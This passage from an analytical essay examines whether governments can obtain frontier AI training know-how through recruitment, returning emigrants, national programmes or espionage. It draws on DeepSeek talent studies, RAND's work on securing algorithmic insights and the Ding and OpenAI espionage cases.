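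Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a determined state can always build last year's model, but they think it can't keep up with a frontier that moves every few months. They estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026, because of better methods and cheaper hardware. For a state that wants only that older level of capability, they recommend keeping copies of open-weight models and enough domestic computing power to run them.

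The conclusion seems right for a country with neither chips nor an AI industry, but the paper is weak evidence about know-how in particular. Woodward and Rogoyski list know-how alongside chips, power and money, but don't try to measure how much each matters. They report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models, but those figures would be the same if compute were the only barrier.

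Their discussion of Britain points to a shortage of compute. The country has many strong AI researchers, and DeepMind began in London, though it now belongs to Google's parent company. Yet Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. If power is a fair guide to compute, and the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a team using Isambard-AI would need methods 37 to 41 months ahead of the leaders' to compensate. Being a year behind in methods would multiply the compute needed by only 2.8. The lack of chips therefore looks like a much larger problem for Britain's public programme, even if its researchers know less than those at the leading companies.

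Importing a computing cluster would not enable a country without such researchers to train a frontier model, just as buying the equipment probably would not have enabled Libya to build a nuclear bomb.

### What went wrong at Meta

Meta is the clearest example of an organisation that had both chips and experienced staff and still did badly. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. Meta advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, but the ranking was for an experimental version, and the model people could download ranked far lower. Meta had still not released Behemoth when it began to rebuild its AI work that summer.

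*Muse Wonder*, Meta's October 2026 announcement, says that the company had begun a "ground-up overhaul" fourteen months earlier and had rebuilt its technical systems from first principles. Meta would hardly have done this if it had thought the old systems were good enough.

The causes are much less certain. The infighting in the Llama team that Nathan Lambert described is only a rumour, and Meta denied anonymous claims that it had trained the models on test questions. The public record doesn't show whether Meta lacked technical knowledge, managed its people badly or made a few expensive mistakes. Only a lack of technical knowledge would count as missing know-how in the narrow sense, although communal tacit knowledge is hard to use in a team that can't work together.

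Meta then recovered quite quickly, and by late 2026, about eighteen months after Llama 4, it was back among the leading developers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first model from its new laboratory on 8 April 2026, about eight months into the overhaul. Muse Wonder followed in October, with leading results on tests of personal and professional agents, memory and coding. In November the company released a small model, Muse Ember. According to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), no model on the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis both scored higher and cost less per task.

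A government starting a national project would probably take longer than Meta did. Meta kept the engineers who had run clusters of 100,000 chips, could recruit from nearby rivals, and trained Muse Wonder in its own gigawatt-scale data centre. A new project might have none of these advantages. But Meta's recovery suggests that a rich organisation can replace a failed team and a flawed training system in little more than a year, if it can find the people.

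OpenAI may have had a milder problem of the same kind. *RL environments and RL for science*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its progress came from post-training alone. It adds that OpenAI has since "fixed their pretraining problems". If this is right, even the company that started the boom in large language models had trouble with a stage of training it had already mastered at a smaller size. It still stayed near the front because it was ahead in reinforcement learning.

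### Short secrets and missing chips

One objection to the argument about secret methods is that many of them can be explained too quickly to stay secret. Aschenbrenner accepted that an employee could pass on many key secrets in a short conversation, but replied that trading firms have the same problem and still keep their advantage. Trading firms, though, have a strong reason to hide profitable strategies, whereas several strong AI developers choose to publish what they find. A method stays secret only until one of these developers discovers and publishes it. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish a great deal, so a government's engineers could learn many of the leading developers' methods without hiring their former employees.

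Missing a few methods may also set a follower back less than it seems, because the methods' benefits overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the innovations they had tested, the total saving over an LSTM was 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold. A follower with most of the methods would probably get a larger share of the benefit than its share of the methods, at least for small models. But this doesn't help with skills that are hard to put in a paper, such as tracing a silent fault on a large cluster.

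There is a different objection to the argument about missing industries. Most governments have never had enough chips to attempt a frontier model, and many have not tried, so their lack of one is almost no evidence about their know-how.

The lack of chips may itself result partly from missing know-how. Investors have little reason to pay for large clusters in a country without a team they expect to use them well. The two shortages would then reinforce each other, and comparing countries couldn't separate their effects. A better test would be a government that bought a very large number of chips before it had its own AI industry. The closest case is probably the United Arab Emirates, which has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even there, much of the hardware expertise is still American.

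## Can states hire the know-how? Recruitment, returning emigrants and national programmes

A government with chips but no experienced engineers can try to hire some. Successful nuclear weapons programmes rarely gave foreigners important work, but AI engineers are easier to approach than weapons designers because they work for ordinary companies, put their names on papers and change jobs often. It is less clear how much of the know-how each engineer can bring and whether enough of them would come.

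### How much one recruit can bring

A recruit can answer questions that nobody thought to cover in writing, and can warn new colleagues about ideas that failed at the recruit's previous company. One recruit can be enough for a team that lacks only a particular insight, such as OpenAI's method for training reasoning models. One visitor can also pass on a skill to people who already have most of it, as the Russian physicist did in Glasgow.

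A recruit is less useful if none of their colleagues has worked on a large training run, because much of the know-how is spread across a team. A new team therefore needs people from several specialities, preferably people who have already worked together.

Tencent, a Chinese internet company, seems to have hired this way. According to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), nearly 70 specialists left Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's main models, within a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. These figures are third-hand, from two other Chinese outlets. The new hires worked on computing infrastructure, data engineering and visual models, so Tencent gained a good part of a working team. But Tencent already trained its own models, and even 30 people might have struggled at an organisation that didn't.

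Star researchers also move between American companies. In the summer of 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* points out that constant movement harms research, which depends on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that stay together. Meta spent heavily on recruits for its new laboratory, but several soon left. Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up, lost four of its co-founders within a year.

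If those companies can't keep people, a government institute will probably find it even harder. Axios reports that top researchers want computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own approach, and that some want shares in a company about to go public. A rich government can offer computing power and a large salary, but it can't easily offer shares, and officials paying for a national project may not want to give up control of it.

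### States and the companies on their territory

Companies do most of the hiring that people attribute to countries. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and private investors financed Moonshot AI. The Chinese state influences this market through grants, visas and, more recently, restrictions on leaving the country.

China has recruited scientists from abroad for decades. *China in Transition*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, describes city programmes, such as Shenzhen's Peacock Plan and Shanghai's Pujiang Talents Program, that compete with the central ones. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the government has added a visa for scientists and generous research grants in the past two years, but still has trouble attracting foreigners. People who took their first degree in the United States rarely go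 to work in China. In 2025, 30 researchers with Chinese first degrees were working in the United States for each researcher with an American first degree working in China.

Programmes aimed at emigrants have done better, though scholars disagree about whom they attract. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, counts 31 scientists who returned in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. It also finds that the best Chinese scientists in America became slightly more likely to return than weaker ones. But CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* cites a *Science* paper on China's talent plans, which found that scientists willing to give up a foreign post had weaker publication records than those who preferred to stay. Both could be right, since many scientists return without joining a talent plan.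 Neither result is specific to AI, and a publication record is weak evidence of whether someone can keep a cluster running.

In AI, companies do much of the recruiting themselves. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou looking for researchers willing to return to China at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference held in North America that year. A doctoral student in Texas told the outlet that about 30% of the AI researchers around him went back to China, but this is one person's casual estimate about his acquaintances.

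Companies have hired some very senior people too. Wu Yonghui, a long-serving research leader at Google, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to run research at Seed. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI the same year and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Both companies had thousands of engineers and many chips, the conditions in which one well-informed person can make the most difference.

To get past the know-how barrier, China's government could enlist ByteDance and benefit from everyone the company has hired. A government with no such company has to set up an organisation and recruit its staff.

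### Where DeepSeek's researchers studied and worked

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a team outside the United States that approached the frontier. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, April 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people named on the company's first five papers and identified the earlier employers and universities of 201. The Hoover Institution reports that 171 of these 201 were then at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones, and that 49 had held a research position in the United States at some point.

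That is 24% of the 201 DeepSeek authors. Zegart and Johnston found that 63% of this smaller group had spent only a year in America, so fewer than one in ten of the 201 had been there longer.

An update by the Hoover Institution in June 2026 covered seven papers and 356 authors:

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known careers | 201 | 271 |
| Whole recorded career in China | 55% | 53.5% |
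| Any American position | 24% | 30% |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors with known careers have no recorded position outside China. Among those who moved between countries, 70% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them also returned.

Experience abroad appears to be more common among the senior staff. The study identifies a "key team" of 31 people who worked on all seven papers, and only ten of them have spent their whole careers in China. Up to 21, or about two-thirds, therefore have some experience abroad, compared with less than half of all the authors. The 80 people who had held any American position averaged 4,108 citations each, which suggests that they were unusually accomplished.

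Johnston and Zegart see this as evidence against the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced staff. It is some evidence, but citations are a poor measure of experience in training models. As they acknowledge, the citation counts rose partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's own papers. An author could also have many publications without ever restarting a crashed training run.

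A bigger limitation for the question of imported know-how is that the study's published totals don't separate a year in a US university laboratory from five years training models at Google in the United States. A visiting student might learn how good researchers choose problems, and make friends who later answer questions, but wouldn't learn how to run a cluster of 10,000 chips. DeepSeek most likely learned that on its own clusters. By September 2026 it was advertising about 150 engineering jobs that asked for two to ten years' experience (Tao, 2026, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*), and it could expect to find applicants in China.

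### How many Chinese researchers stay in America

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, took a sample of 675 authors whose papers NeurIPS accepted in 2019 and tracked the 100 who came from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

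In the Hoover study, by contrast, most of the researchers with American experience had gone back. The results differ because the studies chose their people differently. The Hoover study looked at people named on DeepSeek papers, who are likely to have a connection with China, so it includes hardly any of the people who stayed in California. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people who were all in the United States, which is the right way to measure how many leave. Their sample of 100 is small, however, and the true share going to China could easily be anywhere between 5% and 18%. They also followed published researchers, of whom only 41 were working for American companies in 2025, so we can learn little from the study about engineers who publish nothing.

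A state may gain the know-how it needs even if only a small share of its emigrant researchers return. Two of the ten who returned founded companies, two took leading positions at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who set up Moonshot AI in 2023. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that he finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, in four years, after internships at Google and Meta, and that Apple wanted to hire him. If Yang had stayed in the United States, the average of 87 in 100 would barely have changed, but China might not have had the company that made its best open-weight models of 2026.

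It's hard to say how much of Moonshot's success came from what its founder had learned in America. Large language models were far smaller in 2019, so he can't have brought home the methods for training a model with a trillion parameters. He brought research judgement, personal contacts, and a reputation that attracted investors and staff. The company's engineers must have learned most of the rest afterwards.

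More Chinese AI researchers are now staying in China. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* examined more than 10,000 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2025. Of those with a first degree from China, 69% were working there, up from 57% in 2022. The figure was 37% in the 2019 sample that Sheehan and Zhuang describe, though it may not be exactly comparable. China had also overtaken the United States in the share of all the researchers working there, by 41% to 34%.

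China also depends little on foreigners. In the sample, 57% of authors took their first degree in China and 69% of those work there, which comes to about 39% of the whole sample. In total, 41% of the sample works in China, so roughly 19 of every 20 leading researchers working there also took their first degree there. The United States is still a net importer of researchers and China a net exporter, but China produces more than half of the world's leading AI researchers, so it can lose many of them and still have plenty.

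### Imported or grown at home

Zwetsloot reports in *China's Approach to Tech Talent* that officials in Beijing saw America's ability to keep Chinese researchers as a serious obstacle to their ambitions. DeepSeek and Moonshot then got close to the frontier even though most of those researchers stayed in the United States.

This suggests that China developed most of its training know-how at home. If it had depended on experienced staff from American companies, DeepSeek's papers would probably list many more of them. A few hundred people who had worked mostly in China, together with plenty of published research and enough chips to practise on, seem to have been sufficient.

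The case that imported know-how mattered rests on a much smaller number of people. Someone who has never left China can still learn from a colleague who has, so we can't assume that foreign know-how reached none of the 53.5% with wholly Chinese careers. SCCEI found that returning scientists improved the work of their local collaborators. If the same happens in AI, the twenty people with experience abroad in a key team of 31 could matter more than their share of the author list suggests. China also imported a great deal of know-how without anyone moving, since the transformer and Chinchilla came from public papers.

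Most plausibly, returning emigrants brought back research training and contacts, and Chinese companies developed the practical skills of large-scale training themselves. But counts of affiliations can't rule out that a handful of recruits from OpenAI or Google supplied the crucial methods. Either way, China is a poor model for a small country. It could do without most of its emigrants because it had so many other researchers and so many companies to train them.

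### Keeping experts at home

China has begun to treat its AI staff as people other countries might want to hire. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Similar rules had long applied to some people in state companies and sensitive research. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers were asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

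Formal rules followed on 15 September, allowing the government to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology-trade rules or endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that such terms are vague enough to give officials broad authority (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. The limits aren't a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether they cover every family (黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the Bloomberg report).

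These measures show that Chinese officials believe people carry something worth keeping in the country. They are weaker evidence that people actually do, because governments also restrict travel to protect ordinary secrets or to stop companies from moving abroad. Worries grew after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later made it undo. Such an acquisition transfers a whole team at once, which a travel ban on individuals would help to prevent.

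The restrictions could also reduce the supply of returnees. Chinese researchers in California may hesitate to go home if they would then need permission to visit friends or attend a conference abroad. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), another account of the same report, gives Bloomberg's view that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Those who leave early would take less know-how with them, but they might never return with what they learn abroad.

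The Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the American licence rule of June 2026 for Anthropic's best models also applied to foreigners living in the United States. If the rule had also covered training methods, American companies would have had to shut out many of their own staff, and other governments could have offered those people jobs.

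### Programmes that began with less

The United Arab Emirates has come closest to hiring a team. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B, then the largest open-weight model. Several of its main developers came from LightOn, a small French company that had worked with the institute. They trained it on up to 4,096 rented chips.

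Falcon-180B shows that a rich state can quickly get a serious model this way. It beat Meta's Llama 2 on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models, but by little more than a point, after using about 4.5 times as much training compute. It was clearly behind GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier. Three of its authors, Julien Launay, Daniel Hesslow and Baptiste Pannier, then left and founded Adaptive ML. The institute's next three generations of Falcon, up to 2025, were much smaller, at 34 billion parameters or fewer. The institute may have chosen smaller models because they are cheaper to run, but the change would also be expected if a hired team had taken some of the know-how with it when it left.

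A second Emirati programme tries to avoid that problem. MBZUAI, a state university for AI, chose as its president Eric Xing, formerly a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and it has laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. Researchers can therefore work for the Emirates without moving there. Its first well-known reasoning model, K2 Think, was built on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In December 2025 the university released K2-V2, which it had trained from scratch. (Neither has anything to do with Moonshot's Kimi K2.)

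Switzerland had both researchers and chips. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained the language model Apertus with the national computing centre, whose Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 advanced chips. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same as Llama 3 70B, which Meta had released seventeen months earlier.

In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five groups to compete in training AI models, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG, the games company NC and the start-up Upstage, and helped them with chips and data. In January 2026 it dropped two of them. One was Naver Cloud, among the country's strongest AI companies, because part of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen, which broke the rule that teams had to do the training themselves. That rule makes the competition unusually informative, because many national models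 elsewhere began as somebody else's weights, and a good score for one of those is little evidence that its developers could have trained it from scratch.

The table compares four of these models with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. For the first four, compute is six times the number of parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of tokens. The compute figure for Kimi K2.5 is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (operations) | Standing at release |
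|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | United Arab Emirates | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Slightly better than Llama 2, well behind GPT-4 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Strong among models with fully public data, far from the frontier |
| K2-V2 | United Arab Emirates | December 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | Between Alibaba's models of September 2024 and April 2025, by its developers' account |
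| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | South Korea | January 2026 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | About level with DeepSeek's model of August 2025 in mathematics, by the company's account |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Level with the best closed models of mid-2025 |

Apertus, K2-V2 and Kimi K2.5 came out within five months of each other and used about the same training compute, but Kimi was far more capable. A shortage of chips for the final run can't explain the difference. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, probably spent much more on experiments and reinforcement learning, and may have trained on the outputs of stronger models. Its staff had also trained several earlier generations of models.

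The programmes' different aims may also explain part of the gap, so it can't all be attributed to know-how. The Swiss team wanted a model that anyone could inspect and that covered more than a thousand languages, and it left out data whose owners had objected to its use for AI. MBZUAI also published its data and training records. A team that accepts such limits will get a weaker model even if it knows everything Moonshot knows. Still, owning enough chips for a run of this size gives a government little assurance that it can reach the frontier.

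South Korea is closer to the opposite case, with good people and modest compute. Carnegie found that 77% of South Korea's leading researchers stay in the country, the second-highest rate after the United States, and that the Korean technical university KAIST now ranks third in the world for producing them. LG says its entry in the competition, K-EXAONE, ranked seventh among the world's open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026. The Korean teams relied on large companies and home-trained engineers, as China did, and apparently recruited few foreigners.

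India's government has tried to start an AI industry by supplying chips, and promised about 4,000 to the start-up Sarvam. In February 2026 Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The company said the model beat DeepSeek's R1, then a year old, on most tests. India has many talented engineers, but many of the best leave. None of its institutions is among Carnegie's top thirty, and its share of leading researchers fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025. So far India has shown that it can follow about a year behind on some measures, which might be enough for public services but not for competing with the leaders.

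Saudi Arabia has put more emphasis on Arabic and on data centres. Early versions of its national model, ALLaM, were Llama 2 models trained further. The state-owned company Humain has since taken over the work and ordered very large numbers of chips. A version with 34 billion parameters, released in August 2025, was aimed at Arabic speakers, so its distance from the frontier is weak evidence about what Humain's staff could do with those chips.

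None of these programmes had reached the frontier by 2026, but they also had far fewer chips than the leaders. For example, Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took about 80 times as much training compute as Apertus, the Swiss model. With perfect know-how, the Swiss team would probably still have fallen far short of the frontier, though by less than it did.

For countries in this position, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooling resources with neighbours and developing talent steadily. Pooling makes sense for know-how as well as chips. If three countries have ten experienced people each, a joint team of thirty is more likely than any one national team to include someone who can trace a silent fault. But the joint team would have to agree on whose language, companies and laws come first, and disputes like this can break up a team.

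### When the experts are leaving

Sanctions make it harder for a state to recruit foreign specialists, who have legal and moral reasons to stay away, and to keep its own, who have new reasons to leave. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the country's total, had left that year, although most still worked for Russian companies.

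Some of the people who left Russia knew how to build large computing clusters. When Yandex, Russia's main search company, sold its Russian business in 2024, the part that remained abroad became Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out AI chips. More than a thousand employees went with it. Moving a whole team is the most complete way to transfer communal tacit knowledge, and in this case the knowledge moved out of Russia.

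Yet Russian developers kept training models. In November 2025 Sber, a state-controlled bank, released the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters and closely follows DeepSeek's published design. Russia therefore kept or replaced enough people for a large training run, despite emigration and limits on chip imports. The model was not at the frontier, which Russia could hardly have reached with so few advanced chips. The open design must have helped, because a team that has lost some of its best researchers can have those who remain work on the problems DeepSeek didn't solve.

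Russia had a large technology industry before its specialists emigrated. Iran and North Korea are more isolated, and neither has a known model of comparable size. Their shortage of chips would be enough to explain that, so we can't tell from their cases whether they also lack people with the know-how.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a study of people who had run large training jobs themselves and then joined a team that hadn't. Someone could start with the Hoover study and sort the DeepSeek researchers it covers by their work abroad, separating those who spent a year at a university from those who spent a year on a company's training team. If DeepSeek's early progress depended on a few people from the second group, hiring would look much more effective than it does now.

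Korea's competition could test the value of hired know-how more fairly than comparing countries does. A government could give several teams the same chips, data and rules, let some of them hire engineers from a leading company, and publish how much compute each team wasted and how good its model was. With only a few teams, the result would be rough, but it would separate the effect of people from the effect of chips better than any existing public evidence.

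The Gulf states may unintentionally run a larger version of this test. If Humain or an Emirati laboratory seriously tries to build a general frontier model, has frontier-scale compute for its own training, and still falls a year behind, a lack of know-how would be the first explanation to consider. If it catches up, the next step would be to check how many experienced people it hired and how many of them moved together.

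## Can know-how be stolen? Espionage and copying from model outputs

A government that can't recruit the engineers it needs might try to steal what they know. Spies can bring back documents, code and overheard conversations, so theft should transfer explicit knowledge much better than tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb and still took four years to copy it. Someone stealing from an AI company has an advantage over those bomb spies, because a copied program does exactly what the original does. The value of the theft therefore depends on how much of the company's know-how is already in files.

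### What a thief could carry away

Of the things a thief could take from an AI developer, weights are the easiest to use. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. The hobbyists didn't need to know how Meta had trained the model, and they didn't learn from the weights how to train a better one.

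A stolen training method is harder to use than stolen model weights, but may be worth more. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a good method can improve every model its new owner trains, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. A thief who stole this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made any language model they trained much more useful.

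However, a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Thieves often lack the engineers, which limits theft as a way around the know-how barrier. A team that has never trained a large model would need a working training system before it could try a stolen change to the optimiser, which an experienced team could try the same week.

RAND's study excludes raw datasets from its definition of an insight, but a thief might want them more than anything else. A finished dataset contains the results of all the curation, and using it takes no judgement. It is also very large. At about four bytes per token, the 32 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek-V4 would fill roughly 130 terabytes, while the weights of the largest version would take up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter. DeepSeek's data-mixing proportions, which it didn't publish,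 would fit on a page.

An insider, unlike a file, can answer questions. Someone who works at a company for two years also learns by doing the job, and could later use that experience in another country much as a lawful recruit would. Using insiders is the only kind of spying that passes on much tacit knowledge, but it is slow, and one person sees only part of the work.

| What the thief gets | What the recipient can do with it | What the recipient still lacks |
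|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and train it further | The data and methods for making its successor |
| A method | Use it in the next training run | Compute, data and engineers who can fit it to their own system |
| A dataset | Train on it without repeating the curation | The judgement to change the mixture for a different model |
| An insider's knowledge | Avoid known dead ends and ask follow-up questions | The skills of colleagues whose work the insider never saw |

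Weights also reveal part of the method, since anyone who has them can work out the model's design, but they reveal much less about the order of the training data or the experiments that failed.

### Why some methods are easy to steal

RAND published a report on protecting weights in 2024. For the new report, it consulted 20 experts. Ten met for two days in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part separately. They judged which of many routes to a company's secrets attackers of differing strength could use, and how well various defences would work. RAND turned the answers into scores and compared the two sets to find where the proposed defences were too weak or stricter than necessary. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

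The panel had more expertise in security than in training models. RAND lists four participants under security engineering, four under security leadership and three under human espionage, but only one under AI research and one under AI safety. The panel's findings are therefore better evidence about whether a secret could leak than about what a recipient could do with it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that affect how hard a method is to protect:

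- **Size and complexity.** Someone can explain a small trick in a few sentences, whereas a complete training system may have tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** A secret is safer with five researchers than with everyone who runs the cluster.
- **Location.** A method may exist in code, documents, slides or somebody's memory, and usually in several of these at once.
- **Visibility from outside.** Users could see that OpenAI's o1 reasoned at length before answering, but a subtle change to the training procedure may leave no trace in the finished model.

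How much an attacker would want a method also depends on whether it works on other models and chips, and on how long it will stay useful before somebody else discovers it or finds something better.

Even the most valuable methods can be easy to steal. The idea behind the transformer, for example, is compact enough that, if it had been kept secret, someone could have leaked it in a phone call or at a party. Model weights are easier to protect than ideas researchers use every day, because weights are large files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers.

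RAND counts experts' tacit knowledge among the things an attacker might want, and its experts worried a great deal about employees who talk too freely. That worry makes sense for what Collins called relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but haven't. An engineer could mention over dinner that a promising optimiser had failed at large scale, and save a rival months of work. But the conversation wouldn't give the rival the engineer's ability to recognise an abnormal loss curve.

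The amount worth stealing probably grows as teams automate their work, because automation turns part of their skill into code that can leak. Meta's engineers, for example, wrote a tool to find machines that corrupt calculations. A thief with such tools could manage with fewer experienced people, as the company can.

### Who could steal them

RAND sorts attackers into five levels according to the people, time and money behind one operation.

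| Level | Roughly comparable to | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security experience, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | Leading criminal hacking groups, industrial spies |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
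| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of what is public, for years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Level 3 also includes threats from a company's own staff. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal group but already has access to the secrets. RAND thinks defending against either takes about the same investment.

The experts judged several routes feasible even for attackers at the lowest level. Most of these depend on mistakes by the company, such as careless handling of passwords or badly configured systems. The experts also rated attacks through the open-source software that AI developers rely on as highly feasible at every level, but considered tampering with hardware much harder for the two weakest groups. They worried most about people, whether they act deliberately or reveal something by accident.

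This doesn't mean an amateur could steal a frontier training method, because RAND rated single techniques, and a real operation would usually have to combine several. An intruder would also have to recognise what was worth taking among thousands of files, which takes some know-how. But RAND defined its levels by the number of people involved, so AI systems that can do some of the hacking could raise a small group by a level without anyone joining it.

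### What strict secrecy costs the owner

RAND's main recommendation is to divide secrets into compartments, so that few people know a complete method and a spy in one team can't learn what other teams are doing. How much this burdens a company depends on which attackers it wants to stop. Against the two weakest levels of attacker, it mostly needs ordinary good security and a habit of sharing sensitive research only with those who need it. Stopping criminal groups and insiders takes formal compartments, closer screening of new staff and controls on copying files, which staff begin to notice.

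The measures against capable states would change how the company works. They include limits on foreign travel, reviews of staff's social media posts and a ban on working outside approved places. At the highest level, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all work on protected methods would take place on site, and some staff might live there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some of this would take years to prepare and might need government help. They also acknowledge that keeping people in one compartment is especially difficult in AI because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

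Strict compartmentalisation would also have made it harder to find the cause of the slow start-up in the Korean training run, because staff from several companies had to work together to find it. Secrecy caused similar problems in the weapons programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied.

A company could therefore lose its lead through the secrecy meant to protect it. If compartments slowed its progress by a quarter while its rivals kept their pace, a six-month lead would disappear in two years without any theft. The experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth it. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that specially shielded rooms were needed, while most from intelligence thought the rooms were essential for defending against states.

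### The Google and OpenAI cases

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes prosecutors' evidence that he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. While at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own AI company. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

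In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would, but upheld the trade-secret convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor.

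The files Ding took were closely related to training know-how. They described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models, and included chip designs. Such documents could save an experienced team a lot of design work. But Google had built the system around its own chips, so a start-up would have had to get similar chips made or adapt the software to different ones. Adapting the software would have required much of the skill that the documents were supposed to replace. There is no public sign that Ding's company built its supercomputer or that anyone used the files to train a better model.

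The OpenAI case is at a much earlier stage. On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The maximum sentence is five years (Kanchwala, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, 2026). Alfozan is not charged with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government, and he is presumed innocent.

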